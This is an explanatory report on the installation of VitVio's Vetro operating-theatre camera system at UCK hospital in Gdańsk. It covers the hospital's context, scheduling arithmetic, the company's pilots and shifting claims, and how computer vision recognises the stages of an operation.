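# VitVio's AI cameras in the operating theatres of a Gdańsk hospital

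## The Gdańsk deployment and what it is for

Vetro, made by the London startup VitVio, is a system of cameras, sensors and AI software that follows the work in an operating theatre. It builds a live three-dimensional model of the room, recognises which stage an operation has reached and passes that information to hospital staff. In October 2026 VitVio began installing Vetro at the University Clinical Centre in Gdańsk (Uniwersyteckie Centrum Kliniczne, or UCK), a large public teaching hospital on the Baltic coast and VitVio's first in Poland. VitVio and UCK hope that an exact record of when things happen, with warnings when they run late, will let the hospital make better use of its theatres. The cameras do not guide the surgeon or advise on treatment.

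News of the deployment came out on 14 October. Tech.eu's *VitVio brings AI-powered surgical operating system to Poland in UCK Gdańsk partnership* (2026) presented Vetro as a way to monitor theatres, automate documentation and find delays. Głowacka's *Brytyjski startup z polskim kapitałem wchodzi do gdańskiego szpitala* (2026), in the business daily Puls Biznesu, reported that the system would start in selected theatres and later cover the whole operating block. Dina's *A London startup is putting AI cameras into Polish operating theatres* (2026), on the technology site The Next Web, reported that the Polish distributor Medim is coordinating the installation. The phased start is better sourced than Medim's role, because Głowacka had statements from VitVio's chief operating officer and UCK's director, while Dina relied on a report by another site, Unite.AI.

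Vetro's first three functions in Gdańsk are to log the stages of each operation, flag delays and help get teams ready for the next patient. The software for this consists of what VitVio calls AI agents, programs that act on what the cameras detect, for example by alerting a member of staff. Vetro is later due to track surgical instruments and draft the operative note, the written account of what the surgeon did. VitVio already advertises both functions elsewhere, and *VitVio brings its 3D operating room AI to a hospital in Mexico* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists them among Vetro's capabilities, though it relies on the company's word for the notes. The reason for delaying them in Gdańsk is not public. Caution would be a sensible reason, because an error in an operative note goes into the patient's record, which is more serious than a statistic spoiled by a wrongly logged stage.

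Głowacka's article opens with the claim that AI will "manage" the selected theatres, but the functions it lists are more limited. Jakub Kraszewski, UCK's director, told the paper that Vetro should support staff in their daily work, not replace them. Maks Kozarzewski, VitVio's chief operating officer and one of its two Polish founders, argued that theatres lose time to paperwork and avoidable delays. He expects fuller use of theatre hours, less overtime and better planning at UCK, which together might shorten the queues for surgery. Shorter queues are the benefit patients would notice, but also the one least directly linked to what the cameras do.

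VitVio told Stanciuc that Vetro tracks cases, stages and equipment rather than individual people. Hospital Management's coverage of the company's funding had described a broader system that identifies who performs which task, when, where and why. The difference matters to the people in the operating theatre, and it matters legally, because the EU's rules for AI that monitors workers apply from December 2027.

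### What the hospital and the company have not published

As of early December 2026, no price, contract, number of theatres or evaluation plan seems to be public. Stanciuc's report of 29 October is the latest news to mention Gdańsk, and it adds only that installation began that month. There are no results yet, which is unsurprising so soon after installation began.

UCK does publish details of other purchases for its theatres in TED, the European Union's register of public contracts. TED's *35/PN/2026 Dostawa sprzętu medycznego dla UCK* (2026) covers an operating table and an X-ray unit for use during surgery, worth PLN 1.23 million together. It lists the winning and losing bidders and the scoring criteria, which were price (60 points), technical quality (30) and meeting an environmental standard (10). No equivalent notice for Vetro has been found. This need not mean anything irregular, because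 EU law only requires a notice for contracts above a certain value, and a small contract or a free or cheap trial would fall below it.

Another Gdańsk hospital has sought software to help with organisation, more publicly than UCK did. In June 2026 the Polanki children's hospital gave advance notice of a direct award, a purchase without competitive bidding, for AI systems to optimise hospital processes and organise its staff's work (TED, *Dostawa systemów wykorzystujących algorytmy ML/LLM/AI*, 2026). The purchase has no known connection with VitVio.

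The missing evaluation plan is a bigger gap than the missing price. When Poland's Supreme Audit Office (NIK) audited UCK's spending on buildings and equipment for *System oceny inwestycji w ochronie zdrowia* (2023), it examined how the hospital had prepared an investment and what came of it. The same two questions apply to Vetro. To establish what came of Vetro, UCK would need figures from before the cameras went up on how late the first operations started, how long the gaps between patients lasted, and how many operations it cancelled on the day. Nobody can collect those earlier figures to the same standard once the system is running.

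### The hospital

UCK dates from 1945. It is the teaching base of the Medical University of Gdańsk and the largest hospital in Pomerania, the province around the city. According to Dina, it now has 1,241 beds and 4,834 employees. Rada Ministrów's *Uchwała nr 123 Rady Ministrów* (2023), the Polish government's resolution to fund a new children's centre there, listed 1,161 beds and 4,502 employees, so both have grown by about 7 per cent in three years. In 2021 the hospital recorded more than 128,000 hospitalisations, or about 350 a day.

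UCK's surgery is unusually varied. The government's list of its specialties includes eye operations, orthopaedics, neurosurgery, heart surgery and transplants of the heart, lungs, liver and kidneys. UCK also treats cancer at the highest of the three levels in the national oncology network, which has eleven centres in the province according to Uniwersyteckie Centrum Kliniczne's *Analiza dostępności świadczeń* (2026). This variety makes a theatre block hard to plan, because cataract operations all take roughly the same time, while the timing of a transplant depends on when a donor organ becomes available.

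UCK's total number of theatres is harder to establish. Medical University of Gdańsk's *Medical Care* mentions eight operating rooms in the Non-Invasive Medicine Centre, which opened in 2021. The Invasive Medicine Centre, which dates from 2011, has twelve surgical wards for up to 311 patients, but the university does not state how many theatres serve them. It also gives no yearly number of operations. Without a total, "selected theatres" could mean a small or a large share of the hospital's surgery.

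### A day in one theatre

A case is everything that happens between a patient entering the operating theatre and leaving it, and each distinct part of a case is a stage. A nurse checks the patient's identity and the planned operation, and an anaesthetist puts the patient to sleep. The team positions the patient, cleans the skin and covers everything except the site of the operation with sterile drapes. The surgeon then makes the incision, operates and closes the wound, and the patient wakes up and leaves for the recovery room. According to *Meet the Operating Room of the Future*, Future Medicine's profile of VitVio, the company's product follows the stages from the start of anaesthesia to the closing of the wound.

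After the patient leaves, staff remove the used instruments, clean the room and lay out what the next operation needs, while the ward sends the next patient down. The time between one patient leaving and the next entering is called the turnover. The cycle repeats until the last case, after which staff do a final clean. Houston Methodist, an American hospital group, uses a comparable camera system to monitor the whole process, from preparation to after-hours cleaning.

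Hospital staff already record these events manually. Nurses log the times while they are busy with critical tasks, according to Yesil (2026) in *Computer Vision Fixes Operating Room Clock Delays*. MedTech World's *3D spatial AI*, which carries a sponsorship label and quotes VitVio's chief executive at length, says that staff enter the times of the case start, incision and closure afterwards and often get them wrong. VitVio sells the remedy, so its word on how often this happens should count for little. But the errors are easy to explain, because the nurse has more urgent work at the moment of incision and times filled in later tend to be round numbers.

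Small errors matter here because each measurement is the difference between two timestamps. If a nurse's recorded times can be off by five minutes in either direction, the calculated turnover between one patient leaving and the next arriving can be off by ten. That is a third of a half-hour turnover, and probably as much time as any manager could hope to save. Averaging over hundreds of cases reduces random errors but not habitual ones, such as always recording the planned start time instead of the actual one.

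Lost minutes also add up. In a hypothetical theatre open from 8:00 to 15:30, four operations, each planned to occupy the room for 90 minutes, would fill the day exactly with 30-minute turnovers between them.

| Case | Planned | Actual | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8:00–9:30 | 8:20–9:50 | The patient arrived 20 minutes late |
| Second | 10:00–11:30 | 10:20–11:50 | Went to plan, but started late |
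| Third | 12:00–13:30 | 12:35–14:30 | The turnover before it took 45 minutes, and the operation overran by 25 |
| Fourth | 14:00–15:30 | 15:00–16:30 | Went to plan, but started an hour late |

None of the three mishaps is serious, but a full list leaves no spare time to absorb the delays. Each case is delayed by the late start plus every extra minute in the cases and turnovers before it, less any time the team makes up. At 14:30 someone has to decide whether the fourth operation goes ahead. If it does, the team works an hour of overtime. If the hospital cancels it, the theatre is empty for the last hour, and a patient who has fasted since the night before goes home and rejoins the queue. The original plan had a patient in the room for 80 per cent of the opening hours. With the cancellation, that falls to 66 per cent.

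Vetro's first three functions would help at different times. An alert when the surgeon begins to close the wound would let the ward send the next patient earlier and the cleaners wait at the door, which might have saved the 15 minutes in the second turnover. A warning at noon that the list is running 35 minutes late would give the manager time to move the fourth patient to another theatre. The log would help only later, when a planner could see that this kind of operation usually takes 115 minutes and stop booking it for 90. If the next patient is late because no porter is free, or if the recovery room is full, the staff will know about the delay sooner, but none of the three functions will do much to help them end it.

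Saved minutes do not always add up to an extra operation either. In the example, a fifth case would fit only if turnovers took no time and every operation kept to its 90 minutes, because five such operations fill the whole day. With 45-minute operations and 30-minute turnovers, six cases fit into the same hours, and cutting turnovers to 20 minutes makes room for a seventh. The outcome in Gdańsk could therefore depend largely on the choice of theatres. In a theatre used for long, complicated surgery, the realistic gains are less overtime and fewer cancelled last cases, while one with many short operations could treat more people.

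### Queues, staff and money in Poland

Rzeczpospolita's *Polacy mają dość kolejek do lekarzy. AI i start-upy ruszają na ratunek* (2026) reports a survey by the drug company Stada in which two thirds of Poles wanted shorter waits. Only 38 per cent were satisfied with their health system, against a European average of 56 per cent. The survey covers health care in general and does not measure how much of the wait for surgery comes from badly used theatres. In their reported statements, VitVio and UCK have not tied the project to any official figure on waiting times or theatre use, so there is no target for judging the promise of shorter queues.

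Dina puts the EU's shortage of doctors, nurses and midwives at about 1.2 million, and sees it as the reason several companies now make hospitals similar offers. The shortage makes theatre nurses' time more valuable, so a system like Vetro is worth more if it takes over their paperwork. But the shortage also means that many delays come from missing staff, which better information cannot fix. Kraszewski's assurance that Vetro will not replace anyone fits a hospital that struggles to recruit. Michał Lis, who heads a department at the Czerniakowski hospital, put it differently, telling Rzeczpospolita that hospitals were looking for ways to raise their output while minimising personnel costs.

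Hospitals can also monitor a theatre block without cameras. The University Hospital in Kraków (Szpital Uniwersytecki w Krakowie) has a central block of 20 theatres, and its software already displays theatre use, the length of operations, each patient's current status and the rotation of teams, according to the hospital's *List of units*. Such a display is only as accurate as the times it receives. Głowacka reported that VitVio's cameras and sensors connect to UCK's existing information systems. The Gdańsk system is therefore probably new more for where it gets the times than for what it shows managers. If UCK's handwritten or typed times are already fairly accurate, Vetro has less to add.

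Rzeczpospolita found that Polish hospitals often lack the money to introduce such tools. Future Medicine's profile of VitVio mentions waste of more than $1.4 million a year for each operating room in the United States, but American theatre costs are a poor guide to Polish ones, and a saved hour is worth money only if the hospital can use it for another operation or stop paying for it. UCK earned 92 per cent of its revenue in 2021 from contracts with the National Health Fund, the public insurer. The government's resolution on the children's centre notes that limits on treatment of patients under 18 were lifted in 2021, which implies that they still applied to at least some adult care. Where they do, an extra operation on an adult may add to the hospital's costs without matching income. It is unclear how far such limits bind UCK's surgeons in 2026, but they may affect the queues as much as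 the turnover time between operations does.

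## VitVio and its work in England, the United States and Mexico

VitVio had customers before Gdańsk, and their theatres are the obvious place to look for evidence about Vetro. Three of the company's executives came from retail technology. Thomas Knox, the chief executive, was head of product at AiFi, which makes technology for shops without tills, and Aleks Pajewski, the chief product officer, was a product manager there. Peter Rennert, the chief technology officer, held the same post at ThirdEye Labs, which analysed video from inside shops until Standard AI, another cashierless-shop company, bought it. These careers appear in LDV Capital's *Partnering with VitVio to Deliver Real-Time AI Visual Tracking*, a post by one of VitVio's investors. Two of the founders had also worked in medicine, Rennert as an engineer at Siemens Healthcare and Maks Kozarzewski as a developer of medical devices.

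A cashierless shop uses cameras to track what each shopper takes from the shelves and charges them as they leave. Much of this carries over to surgery, where the software likewise has to combine several camera views to locate people and objects, even when someone blocks a view, and detect when a hand picks something up. The founders also have experience installing cameras in large numbers. VitVio's launch announcement, published by Silicon Canals as *Royal Orthopaedic Hospital Leverages VitVio’s AI-powered Platform to Increase the Efficiency*, credits the team with more than 150 installations at AiFi and Standard AI.

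Other parts of the problem are harder in a theatre than in a shop. Many surgical instruments look alike, reflect the light and get covered by hands and drapes, whereas groceries have distinctive packaging and a fixed place on the shelf. Staff in gowns, caps and masks are harder to tell apart than shoppers. Shop staff also find out about mistakes when customers complain about wrong bills or stock counts don't match the records, but if Vetro logs an incision four minutes late, probably nobody will notice unless someone checks the video.

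LDV Capital led VitVio's first funding round, of $2 million, in January 2025. Bek Ventures led an $8 million round that October, which was meant to pay for expansion across American hospitals, according to *VitVio raises $8m in seed funding to automate operating room tasks* (Debbarma, 2025).

### The pilot in Birmingham

VitVio's first pilot was at the Royal Orthopaedic Hospital, a specialist National Health Service (NHS) hospital in Birmingham, England. Digital Health's *Royal Orthopaedic Hospital pilots VitVio to boost surgical safety* (2025) reported on 17 January that the pilot aimed to make operations safer and more efficient. Cameras and sensors would track the stages of surgery, the use of tools and staff compliance with safety protocols. A dashboard would show progress, estimate the time remaining and warn of departures from the protocol. Afterwards, the surgical team would get a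 report to discuss in a debriefing. The announcement did not give the number of theatres, the length of the pilot or a target.

Steve Washbourne, the hospital's finance director, said in its statement that he hoped the technology would "help us drive improvement in our theatres" and let staff concentrate on patients. No surgeon or nurse commented. According to the minutes in Royal Orthopaedic Hospital's *Trust Board Public* (2025), the papers for a board meeting that February, the hospital was £2.4 million in deficit for the year by December 2024.

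The same papers suggest a possible safety motive for the pilot. Between October 2023 and March 2024, the hospital had an unusually high rate of wound infections after knee replacements and spinal surgery compared with other hospitals. LDV Capital listed infection risk among the things VitVio's software evaluates. Neither the hospital nor the company has connected the pilot with those infections, but reducing them would have been a measurable safety goal.

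No results from Birmingham seem to be public. The agenda for the February board meeting has no item on VitVio, but the meeting took place less than three weeks after the announcement. There is also no sign of the pilot in trial registers or medical journals. This is not suspicious in itself, because hospitals can run a pilot as service improvement without registering it as research. Some companies do test their systems in research studies. The Health Research Authority's *Intelligent Operating Room (InOR) for Orthopaedic Surgery* describes a feasibility study of Digital Surgery's AI in knee replacements at University College London Hospital.

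The available sources contain endorsements rather than results. Future Medicine's profile of VitVio presents the Birmingham partnership as real-world validation but gives no figures. In *VitVio* (Chowdhry, 2025), Cem Sertoglu of Bek Ventures said that the firm had invested again because it was seeing "measurable differences in how operating rooms actually run". Bek has not published any such measurements, and as a shareholder it has an interest in praising the company.

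A good result in Birmingham would not necessarily apply to UCK. The Royal Orthopaedic does planned bone and joint surgery, which is easier to schedule than UCK's mixture, which includes transplants. Knox described it as one of Britain's leading hospitals for efficiency, so there may be less wasted time for VitVio to recover. Its computer systems may also differ. *All ROYAL ORTHOPAEDIC HOSPITAL NHS TRUST articles*, a page from the health trade journal HSJ, lists a story about one of the last seven NHS trusts with paper records choosing an electronic records supplier. If that trust was the Royal Orthopaedic, as the listing suggests, VitVio may have had fewer systems to connect to there than at UCK.

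### New York and Veracruz

Even less is known about VitVio's work in the United States. Stanciuc reported that the company works with specialist hospitals in New York, but did not name them. Without names, it is impossible to tell whether they are paying customers or short trials, or how many theatres they involve. No results from these hospitals are known.

Under an agreement announced on 29 October 2026, VitVio is to install Vetro in every theatre of the Hospital Español de Veracruz, a private hospital on Mexico's Gulf coast and VitVio's first customer in Latin America. VitVio said the agreement could eventually cover up to 60 theatres in seven hospitals in the same group. The number of theatres in the Veracruz hospital is not public, so it is unclear how many of the 60 VitVio has secured.

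Equipping a whole hospital at once, instead of starting with selected theatres like UCK, lets a manager see every room and move a delayed patient to whichever is free. But it leaves no theatres without cameras for comparison, so a later improvement could equally be due to new staff or an easier mix of operations. UCK can make that comparison while only some of its theatres have cameras. Veracruz may also find it easier than UCK to recover the cost of the system, because a private hospital can usually charge for an extra operation.

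### A larger British pilot with a competing system

The most useful British evidence may come from a competitor, Proximie. In September 2026 the British company announced a year-long NHS programme with AWS, Amazon's cloud business, and the consultancy Deloitte. According to *Proximie, AWS, Deloitte Launch NHS Surgical AI Pilot* (Robinson, 2026), the programme covers 104 rooms at eight hospital sites and more than 20,000 procedures a year. The rooms include endoscopy suites and catheterisation laboratories, where doctors treat the heart through blood vessels. That is only about 190 procedures per room a year, or less than one per working day, so the programme probably won't include every procedure done in these rooms.

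Proximie's system, like Vetro, is meant to show where time is going. Fixed sensors take one picture per second, and software analyses the images. Unlike VitVio, Proximie and its partners have said in advance what they will measure. Building Better Healthcare's *Proximie, AWS and Deloitte launch NHS AI programme across 104 operating theatres* reports that Deloitte will record the number of cases per list, turnaround times, unused minutes and cancellations before the system goes live, then track them during the year. UCK would need largely the same figures from its own theatres.

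The design still has weaknesses. The hospitals volunteered, so they may be keener to change than most. The published plan mentions no comparison group. Deloitte will help managers change their scheduling and daily meetings, so an improvement could come from that help rather than from the cameras. Deloitte would also be measuring the success of a programme it helped to deliver.

Proximie reports 8.2 per cent more cases and 30 per cent shorter turnovers from earlier NHS installations. For a theatre with four operations a day, 8.2 per cent is one extra operation every three days. Cutting three half-hour turnovers by 30 per cent saves 27 minutes, which is too short for another 90-minute operation but long enough for many kinds of short operation. Computer Weekly's *Beyond telesurgery* reports a larger gain at St Thomas' Hospital in London, where chest surgeons added one major case a day by tightening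 their schedules. But Proximie's scheduling software also learns from three years of patient records, which a hospital could analyse without cameras.

Two of Proximie's findings bear on the value of automatic timekeeping. In 59 per cent of 3,341 cases, the times staff entered by hand overstated the length of the case. This is only a mild bias, since random errors would make about half the entries too long. Building Better Healthcare does not give the size of the errors. In one week that Proximie tracked, early finishes freed significantly more booked time than overruns consumed. If that is typical, hospitals may lose more time by booking too generously than by running late. An accurate log would help planners correct the bookings, but live warnings of delays would do little.

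### VitVio's changing account of what it tracks

VitVio's descriptions of its product now focus less on staff than they once did. Pennic (2025) gave the broadest description in *AI Startup VitVio Raises $8M to Autonomously Optimize Hospital Operating Rooms*, which appeared at the time of the second funding round.

| Date | What the system tracks | What the hospital receives | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
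| January 2025 | Tool use, stages and adherence to safety protocols | Alerts about deviations, time estimates and reports for debriefings | Silicon Canals |
| October 2025 | "who is doing what, when, and where" | Stage logs, staff coordination, time estimates and alerts about deviations | Pennic |
| October 2026 | Cases, stages and equipment rather than individual people | Delay warnings, staff coordination, instrument tracking and operative notes | Stanciuc |

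*Launchpad Company VitVio Launches Digital Platform Powered by Computer Vision and AI*, an undated launch notice from DigitalHealth.London, also promised insights into "staff movements" to help hospitals allocate resources. The sponsored article on MedTech World describes VitVio's system as interpreting how staff and instruments move and interact. Dina observed that the launch notice's older wording was closer than the Gdańsk announcement's to the EU's definition of AI that monitors workers.

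VitVio may have removed functions, or UCK may not have ordered them. The new wording could also describe the same cameras with different reports. According to Stanciuc's article, the live model shows the people in the room, and it is hard to see how software could recognise the start of anaesthesia without observing what someone is doing. "Rather than individual people" therefore probably describes what Vetro stores or reports, not what it detects.

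A cashierless shop has to distinguish between shoppers to bill the right one, but its cameras can follow "person 3" without recording a name. Vetro could do the same with a nurse. Even if it kept no record of individuals, a manager could compare a slow turnover in the log with the staff rota and see who was on duty. A list of the data fields Vetro stores and of who at UCK may see them would settle the matter, but VitVio has not published one.

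### Faces, storage and retention

VitVio's privacy promises mostly concern patients. LDV Capital mentions automatic face blurring and an option to block out sensitive areas of the picture, both to protect patients. Pennic wrote that VitVio anonymises patient data at the point of capture and encrypts it end to end. Stanciuc reported that the company strips "personal details" from the data, a phrase that might cover staff as well. Face blurring would protect staff less, because they already wear masks and colleagues can recognise them by height, posture or where they stand at the table.

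Future Medicine adds that VitVio processes data locally, which could mean on a device in the theatre or on a server elsewhere in the hospital, and does not rule out sending some of the data further. Proximie is more explicit about its own system, in which a device on the ceiling obscures sensitive details before the footage goes to Amazon's cloud. Its technology chief, Richard Carter, told Computer Weekly that keeping all the processing on site would not make economic sense. VitVio has not said publicly whether blurred video ever leaves the hospital.

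VitVio also does not seem to have published how long it keeps footage. Dina reports that Teton, a Danish company with a comparable system, deletes its video after turning it into a 3D representation. Quick deletion would reassure staff who worry about someone replaying their work, but it would also make Vetro's errors harder to find, because the simplest way to check a timestamp is to watch the recording. UCK could keep a small sample for testing and delete the rest, but it has not announced such an arrangement.

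### The savings claim

According to the January 2025 announcement, VitVio calculated its figure of $1.4 million wasted per American operating room each year by multiplying $1,800 in unplanned costs per operation by 744 operations. This gives $1.34 million, which VitVio rounded up. It then multiplied the rounded figure by 35,870 operating rooms to reach $50 billion for the whole country. Without the rounding, the total would be $48 billion.

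VitVio's footnote for the $1,800 cites a 2022 item on MSUToday, Michigan State University's news site, about research at the university's Broad business school. In the announcement, VitVio attributed the cost to "surgical equipment inefficiencies", as did LDV Capital. By October 2025, Pennic and Debbarma were both attributing the same $1,800 to turnover, scheduling and the use of resources instead. Debbarma's article also changed the "unplanned" costs to "avoidable" ones. Neither article cites new research to justify the change in explanation.

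If the $1,800 comes from problems with equipment, instrument tracking might reduce it, but UCK in Gdańsk is not getting the tracking yet. The figure doesn't measure what stage logs and delay warnings would save. Even for equipment, it is an estimate of the whole problem, including any part that VitVio can't solve.

The company has used different numbers for Britain. According to DigitalHealth.London's *VITVIO LTD*, an undated company profile, inefficiency wastes about £91,000 per theatre per month. Across the 3,000 British theatres in the same profile, that would be almost £3.3 billion a year. The profile puts the NHS's entire spending on surgery at £4.5 billion, so nearly three quarters of it would have to be waste, which is hard to believe even if the count includes some private theatres. VitVio estimates that it could initially save just over £10,000 per theatre per month, about a ninth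 of the supposed waste. The profile offers no evidence for either estimate.

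## How cameras recognise the stages of an operation

VitVio has only outlined how Vetro works. Besides cameras, the system uses what Dina called "ambient sensing", but VitVio has not listed the other sensors, named its AI models or published how often it identifies a stage correctly. Other companies and university researchers have published more about similar systems, and their work suggests how the undisclosed parts of Vetro probably work.

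| Step | What VitVio has described | What similar systems suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Filming | Several cameras and unspecified other sensors | Four or more cameras per theatre, running on a shared clock |
| Detection | Vetro shows people and equipment | A neural network finds them in each picture |
| 3D model | A live model of the room | Software matches points between views and calculates their positions |
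| Recognising events | AI agents recognise stages | A second network follows how the detections change over time |
| Output | Stage logs, delay warnings and help with coordinating staff | Timestamps, predicted finish times and text messages |

The best-documented commercial system is made by Apella, a San Francisco company. Houston Methodist Hospital installed it in 2022 in a suite of 15 theatres for heart and chest surgery. *Implementation of Image-Based Artificial Intelligence Is Associated with Increased Case Volume* (Nguyen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes the system's design as background to a test of whether it led to more operations.

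### Finding people and equipment

Each Houston theatre has four cameras on its walls, positioned to suit the room and minimise blind spots. Software can combine their pictures properly only if the cameras take them at the same moment. If two cameras are a tenth of a second out of step, a nurse walking at one metre per second will appear in positions 10 cm apart. *Egosurg* (2025), a research project that recreates an operation from the viewpoint of the people in the room, used the Precision Time Protocol, a standard way of synchronising clocks over a network, to synchronise four wall-mounted cameras.

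Apella's software searches each picture with a YOLO ("You Only Look Once") model, a neural network that locates and classifies objects in a single pass, which makes it fast enough for live video. Many earlier detectors first picked out regions that might contain something and then classified them one at a time. For every part of the picture, a YOLO model predicts rectangular boxes, what each box contains and how likely the prediction is to be right. The software then drops the unlikely boxes and the duplicates.

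The model learns from pictures in which people have already marked the right answers. Apella trained its version to find patients, equipment and staff, and to distinguish staff who have scrubbed for surgery from those who haven't. *Emerging Applications for Computer Vision and Artificial Intelligence* (Osztrogonacz, Chinnadurai and Lumsden, 2023) mentions that it also detects whether the instrument tray on the back table is open. An open tray with no patient in the room, for example, suggests that staff are setting up for the next case.

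A single picture often isn't enough, though. A surgeon leaning over a draped patient could be starting the operation or closing the wound.

### Combining the views

An ordinary camera can't measure distance directly, because a small object nearby can look the same as a large one further away. Two cameras can. Suppose two identical cameras stand B metres apart and point in the same direction, and a lamp is Z metres in front of them. If the lamp is X metres to the right of the first camera's line of sight, it appears fX/Z pixels to the right of the centre of that camera's picture, where f is the focal length of the lens in pixels. The second camera stands B metres further to the right, so in its picture the lamp appears at f(X − B)/Z. The difference between these positions is the disparity, d = fB/Z, which rearranges to:

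Z = fB/d

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, cameras 4 m apart and a disparity of 800 pixels, the lamp is 5 m away. If the software misplaces the lamp by one pixel in one of the pictures, the calculated distance changes by about 6 mm. With the cameras only 12 cm apart, the disparity would be 24 pixels, and the same mistake would change the distance by about 20 cm. Bad timing would cause a larger error than a one-pixel mistake with the cameras 4 m apart, because the 10 cm that the nurse walked corresponds to 20 pixels at a distance of 5 m and would shift the result by 12 or 13 cm.

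However, wide spacing makes it harder to match body parts between pictures, because cameras on opposite walls see different sides of the same nurse. If the software matches the nurse's elbow in one picture with a colleague's in the other, it calculates the wrong position. The cameras in *Egosurg* each have two lenses side by side, which makes matching easier and lets each camera estimate depth on its own.

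Real theatre cameras point inwards from different walls, so the software needs a more general version of the calculation, as well as the exact position and direction of each camera. The *Egosurg* team measured these by moving a wand with three balls around the room. Software then calculated the camera positions that best matched where the balls appeared in all the pictures, using the known distances between the balls to set the scale. A hospital with such a system would have to repeat the measurement if someone knocked a camera out of place.

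Depth cameras avoid some of this work because they can measure distance by timing how long light takes to return. Imperial College London's *3D point-cloud detection of operating room staff and surgical instruments* describes using eight of them to see the operation from every angle and combining their views into a point cloud, a 3D image made of dots. Software then draws boxes around the people in the image.

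Extra viewpoints help most when staff block a camera. Suppose each of four cameras has its view of the operating table blocked 20 per cent of the time. If the blockages were independent, all four cameras would be blocked at once only 0.16 per cent of the time, and at least two, the minimum for calculating a position, would have a clear view 97 per cent of the time. In practice, a large team around the table or a low lamp can block several cameras at once, so the blockages are not independent.

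*PanORama* (Gürbüz, Özsoy and colleagues, 2026) describes a single neural network that shares information between the camera views while interpreting them. A clear view from one camera can then correct a poor view from another, and nobody needs to measure the camera positions. The network assigns every pixel to a particular person, object or part of the background. It scored above 70 per cent on a measure that combines how many objects it found with how closely it traced their outlines. That is better than earlier systems but still leaves many errors.

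The functions that UCK is getting first may not need Vetro's 3D model. Nguyen and colleagues say Apella's event detector works from detected objects and their spatial relationships, and they mention no 3D reconstruction of the room. A 3D model should be more useful for tracking an instrument from one camera's view to another's, which Vetro is due to do in Gdańsk later.

### Recognising events over time

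Apella feeds the detections into a transformer, the type of model behind modern chatbots. The transformer processes a sequence of moments, each with its detected people and objects, much as a chatbot processes a sequence of words. Its main operation, self-attention, calculates how relevant every other moment is to each moment and turns the results into weights that add up to one. It then mixes in information from the other moments in proportion to those weights. The model learns which moments to weight heavily during training.

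A surgeon leaning over the patient is probably making an incision if the drapes went up two minutes ago, but is more likely to be closing the wound after two hours of surgery. A live system can use only what has happened so far. Software that writes the log afterwards can also use what happened next, such as staff taking the drapes down.

Apella trained its system on 137,517 operations by 1,853 surgeons in 315 theatres. It has not disclosed the version of YOLO, the structure of the transformer or how it divided the data between training and testing. If the same theatres appeared in both parts, the test shows how well the system works in theatres it was trained on, but not how well it would work in a new customer's theatres.

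The system also took time to train on the Houston theatres. Workers began installing cameras in September 2022, training began in October, and the full system went live in December. During this period, a quality control team checked the locations and actions the software identified. If Vetro takes as long, it would be fully working in its first Gdańsk theatres around January 2027.

Apella's system records events that nurses rarely have time to enter. Houston's existing records, for example, had no entry between "anaesthesia ready" and the start of the operation, and the cameras added the moment when the patient was draped. A manager can now see whether a delay came from preparing the patient or from waiting for the surgeon. The system also sends text messages when a patient enters, is draped and ready, or leaves, so that a surgeon can wait elsewhere until the team is ready.

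The software predicts when a case will end from the case's current stage and the history of similar cases. If closure began at 11:10 and patients normally leave 25 minutes after closure begins, the forecast is 11:35. Apella reports that its predictions of case length were 24 per cent more accurate than the hospital schedule. It doesn't specify whether it made them before surgery or during it, when some of the time has already elapsed.

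### How often Apella's system is right

Precision is the share of reported events that really happened, and recall is the share of real events that the system reported. Suppose 100 patients enter a theatre and the software reports 99 entries, of which 97 are real. Its precision is 97/99, or 0.98, and its recall is 97/100, or 0.97. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

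The F1 score here is 0.975. F1 treats false alerts and missed ones as equally bad, although their consequences differ. A false closure alert could bring the next patient down half an hour early, while a missed one leaves the ward no worse off than before the cameras. F1 also doesn't measure how far off the timestamps are, so timing needs a separate figure.

Loo, Mcglennen and colleagues (2025) used Apella's system to divide 2,502 knee replacements into eight phases in *Measuring provider-level differences in perioperative workflow using computer vision-based artificial intelligence*. Nguyen and colleagues, taking their figures from that paper, report that the system achieved precision, recall and F1 of at least 0.97 for every event, with median timing errors of 6.4 to 16.9 seconds. Apella says every F1 score is above 0.98. Both can be true, since an event with a precision of 0.97 and a recall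 of 0.995 has an F1 just above 0.98.

Apella advertises this evaluation as independently peer-reviewed. The journal's reviewers may have been independent, but at least one of the study's four authors, Nate Hilger, works for Apella. The company's recommended standards also suit its product. It considers an F1 of 0.98 necessary for live decisions about individual cases and 0.95 to 0.97 generally good enough for operational decisions, but cites no research for either threshold.

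There is more reason to doubt the recall figure than the precision figure. Nguyen and colleagues say that experts checked a random 10 per cent of the events the system detected. This check can reveal false detections but not missed events, which someone can find only by watching video in which the system detected nothing. Nguyen and colleagues don't explain how the validation did this.

Even a recall of 0.98 leaves gaps in many logs. If a case has 14 events and the system catches each with a probability of 98 per cent, independently of the others, the chance of a complete log is 0.98 to the power of 14, or about 75 per cent, so about one case in four would have at least one missed event. At 97 per cent, it would be about one in three. Real misses probably cluster, because a blocked camera can hide several events in a row. More cases would then have complete logs, but some would have large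 gaps. A few gaps hardly affect monthly averages, but they matter to a ward waiting for an alert about a particular patient.

### Comparison with times entered by hand

How much a hospital gains from automatic timestamps depends on how accurate its existing ones are, and the evidence on that is mixed. Houston Methodist's *Ambient Intelligence* describes times based on memory or hurried entries as "often wrong". But a 2024 conference abstract by Lengyel and colleagues, which Nguyen and colleagues cite, found that nurses in the hospital's heart and vascular theatres were quite accurate, with a median error of 17 seconds for a patient's entry and 24 seconds for the exit, against about 10 seconds for Apella's cameras. A gain of 7 to 14 seconds is too small to matter in a half-hour turnover. The cameras' times varied less, though, so they may have avoided occasional large errors, which a median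 doesn't show.

At Stanford Health Care in California, the difference was much larger. Pennic (2026) reports in *Aimbient AI Automates OR Documentation Across Specialties With Human-Level Accuracy* that researchers tested a system made by another company, Aimbient, in 15 theatres for eight months and published the study in JAMA Surgery. The software was as accurate as people who reviewed the video without knowing the software's answers, while nurses' entries were five to six minutes late. Yesil adds that the nurses' delays grew during long transplant operations and late at night. UCK also does transplants, so its manually recorded times may have similar delays.

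A constant delay in recording events does not affect the calculated time between them. If a nurse records both a patient's exit and the next patient's entry five minutes late, the calculated turnover is still correct. But a ward that relies on those entries to know when to send a patient will always be notified five minutes late. If Stanford's delays were fairly constant, cameras would improve its live alerts more than its statistics.

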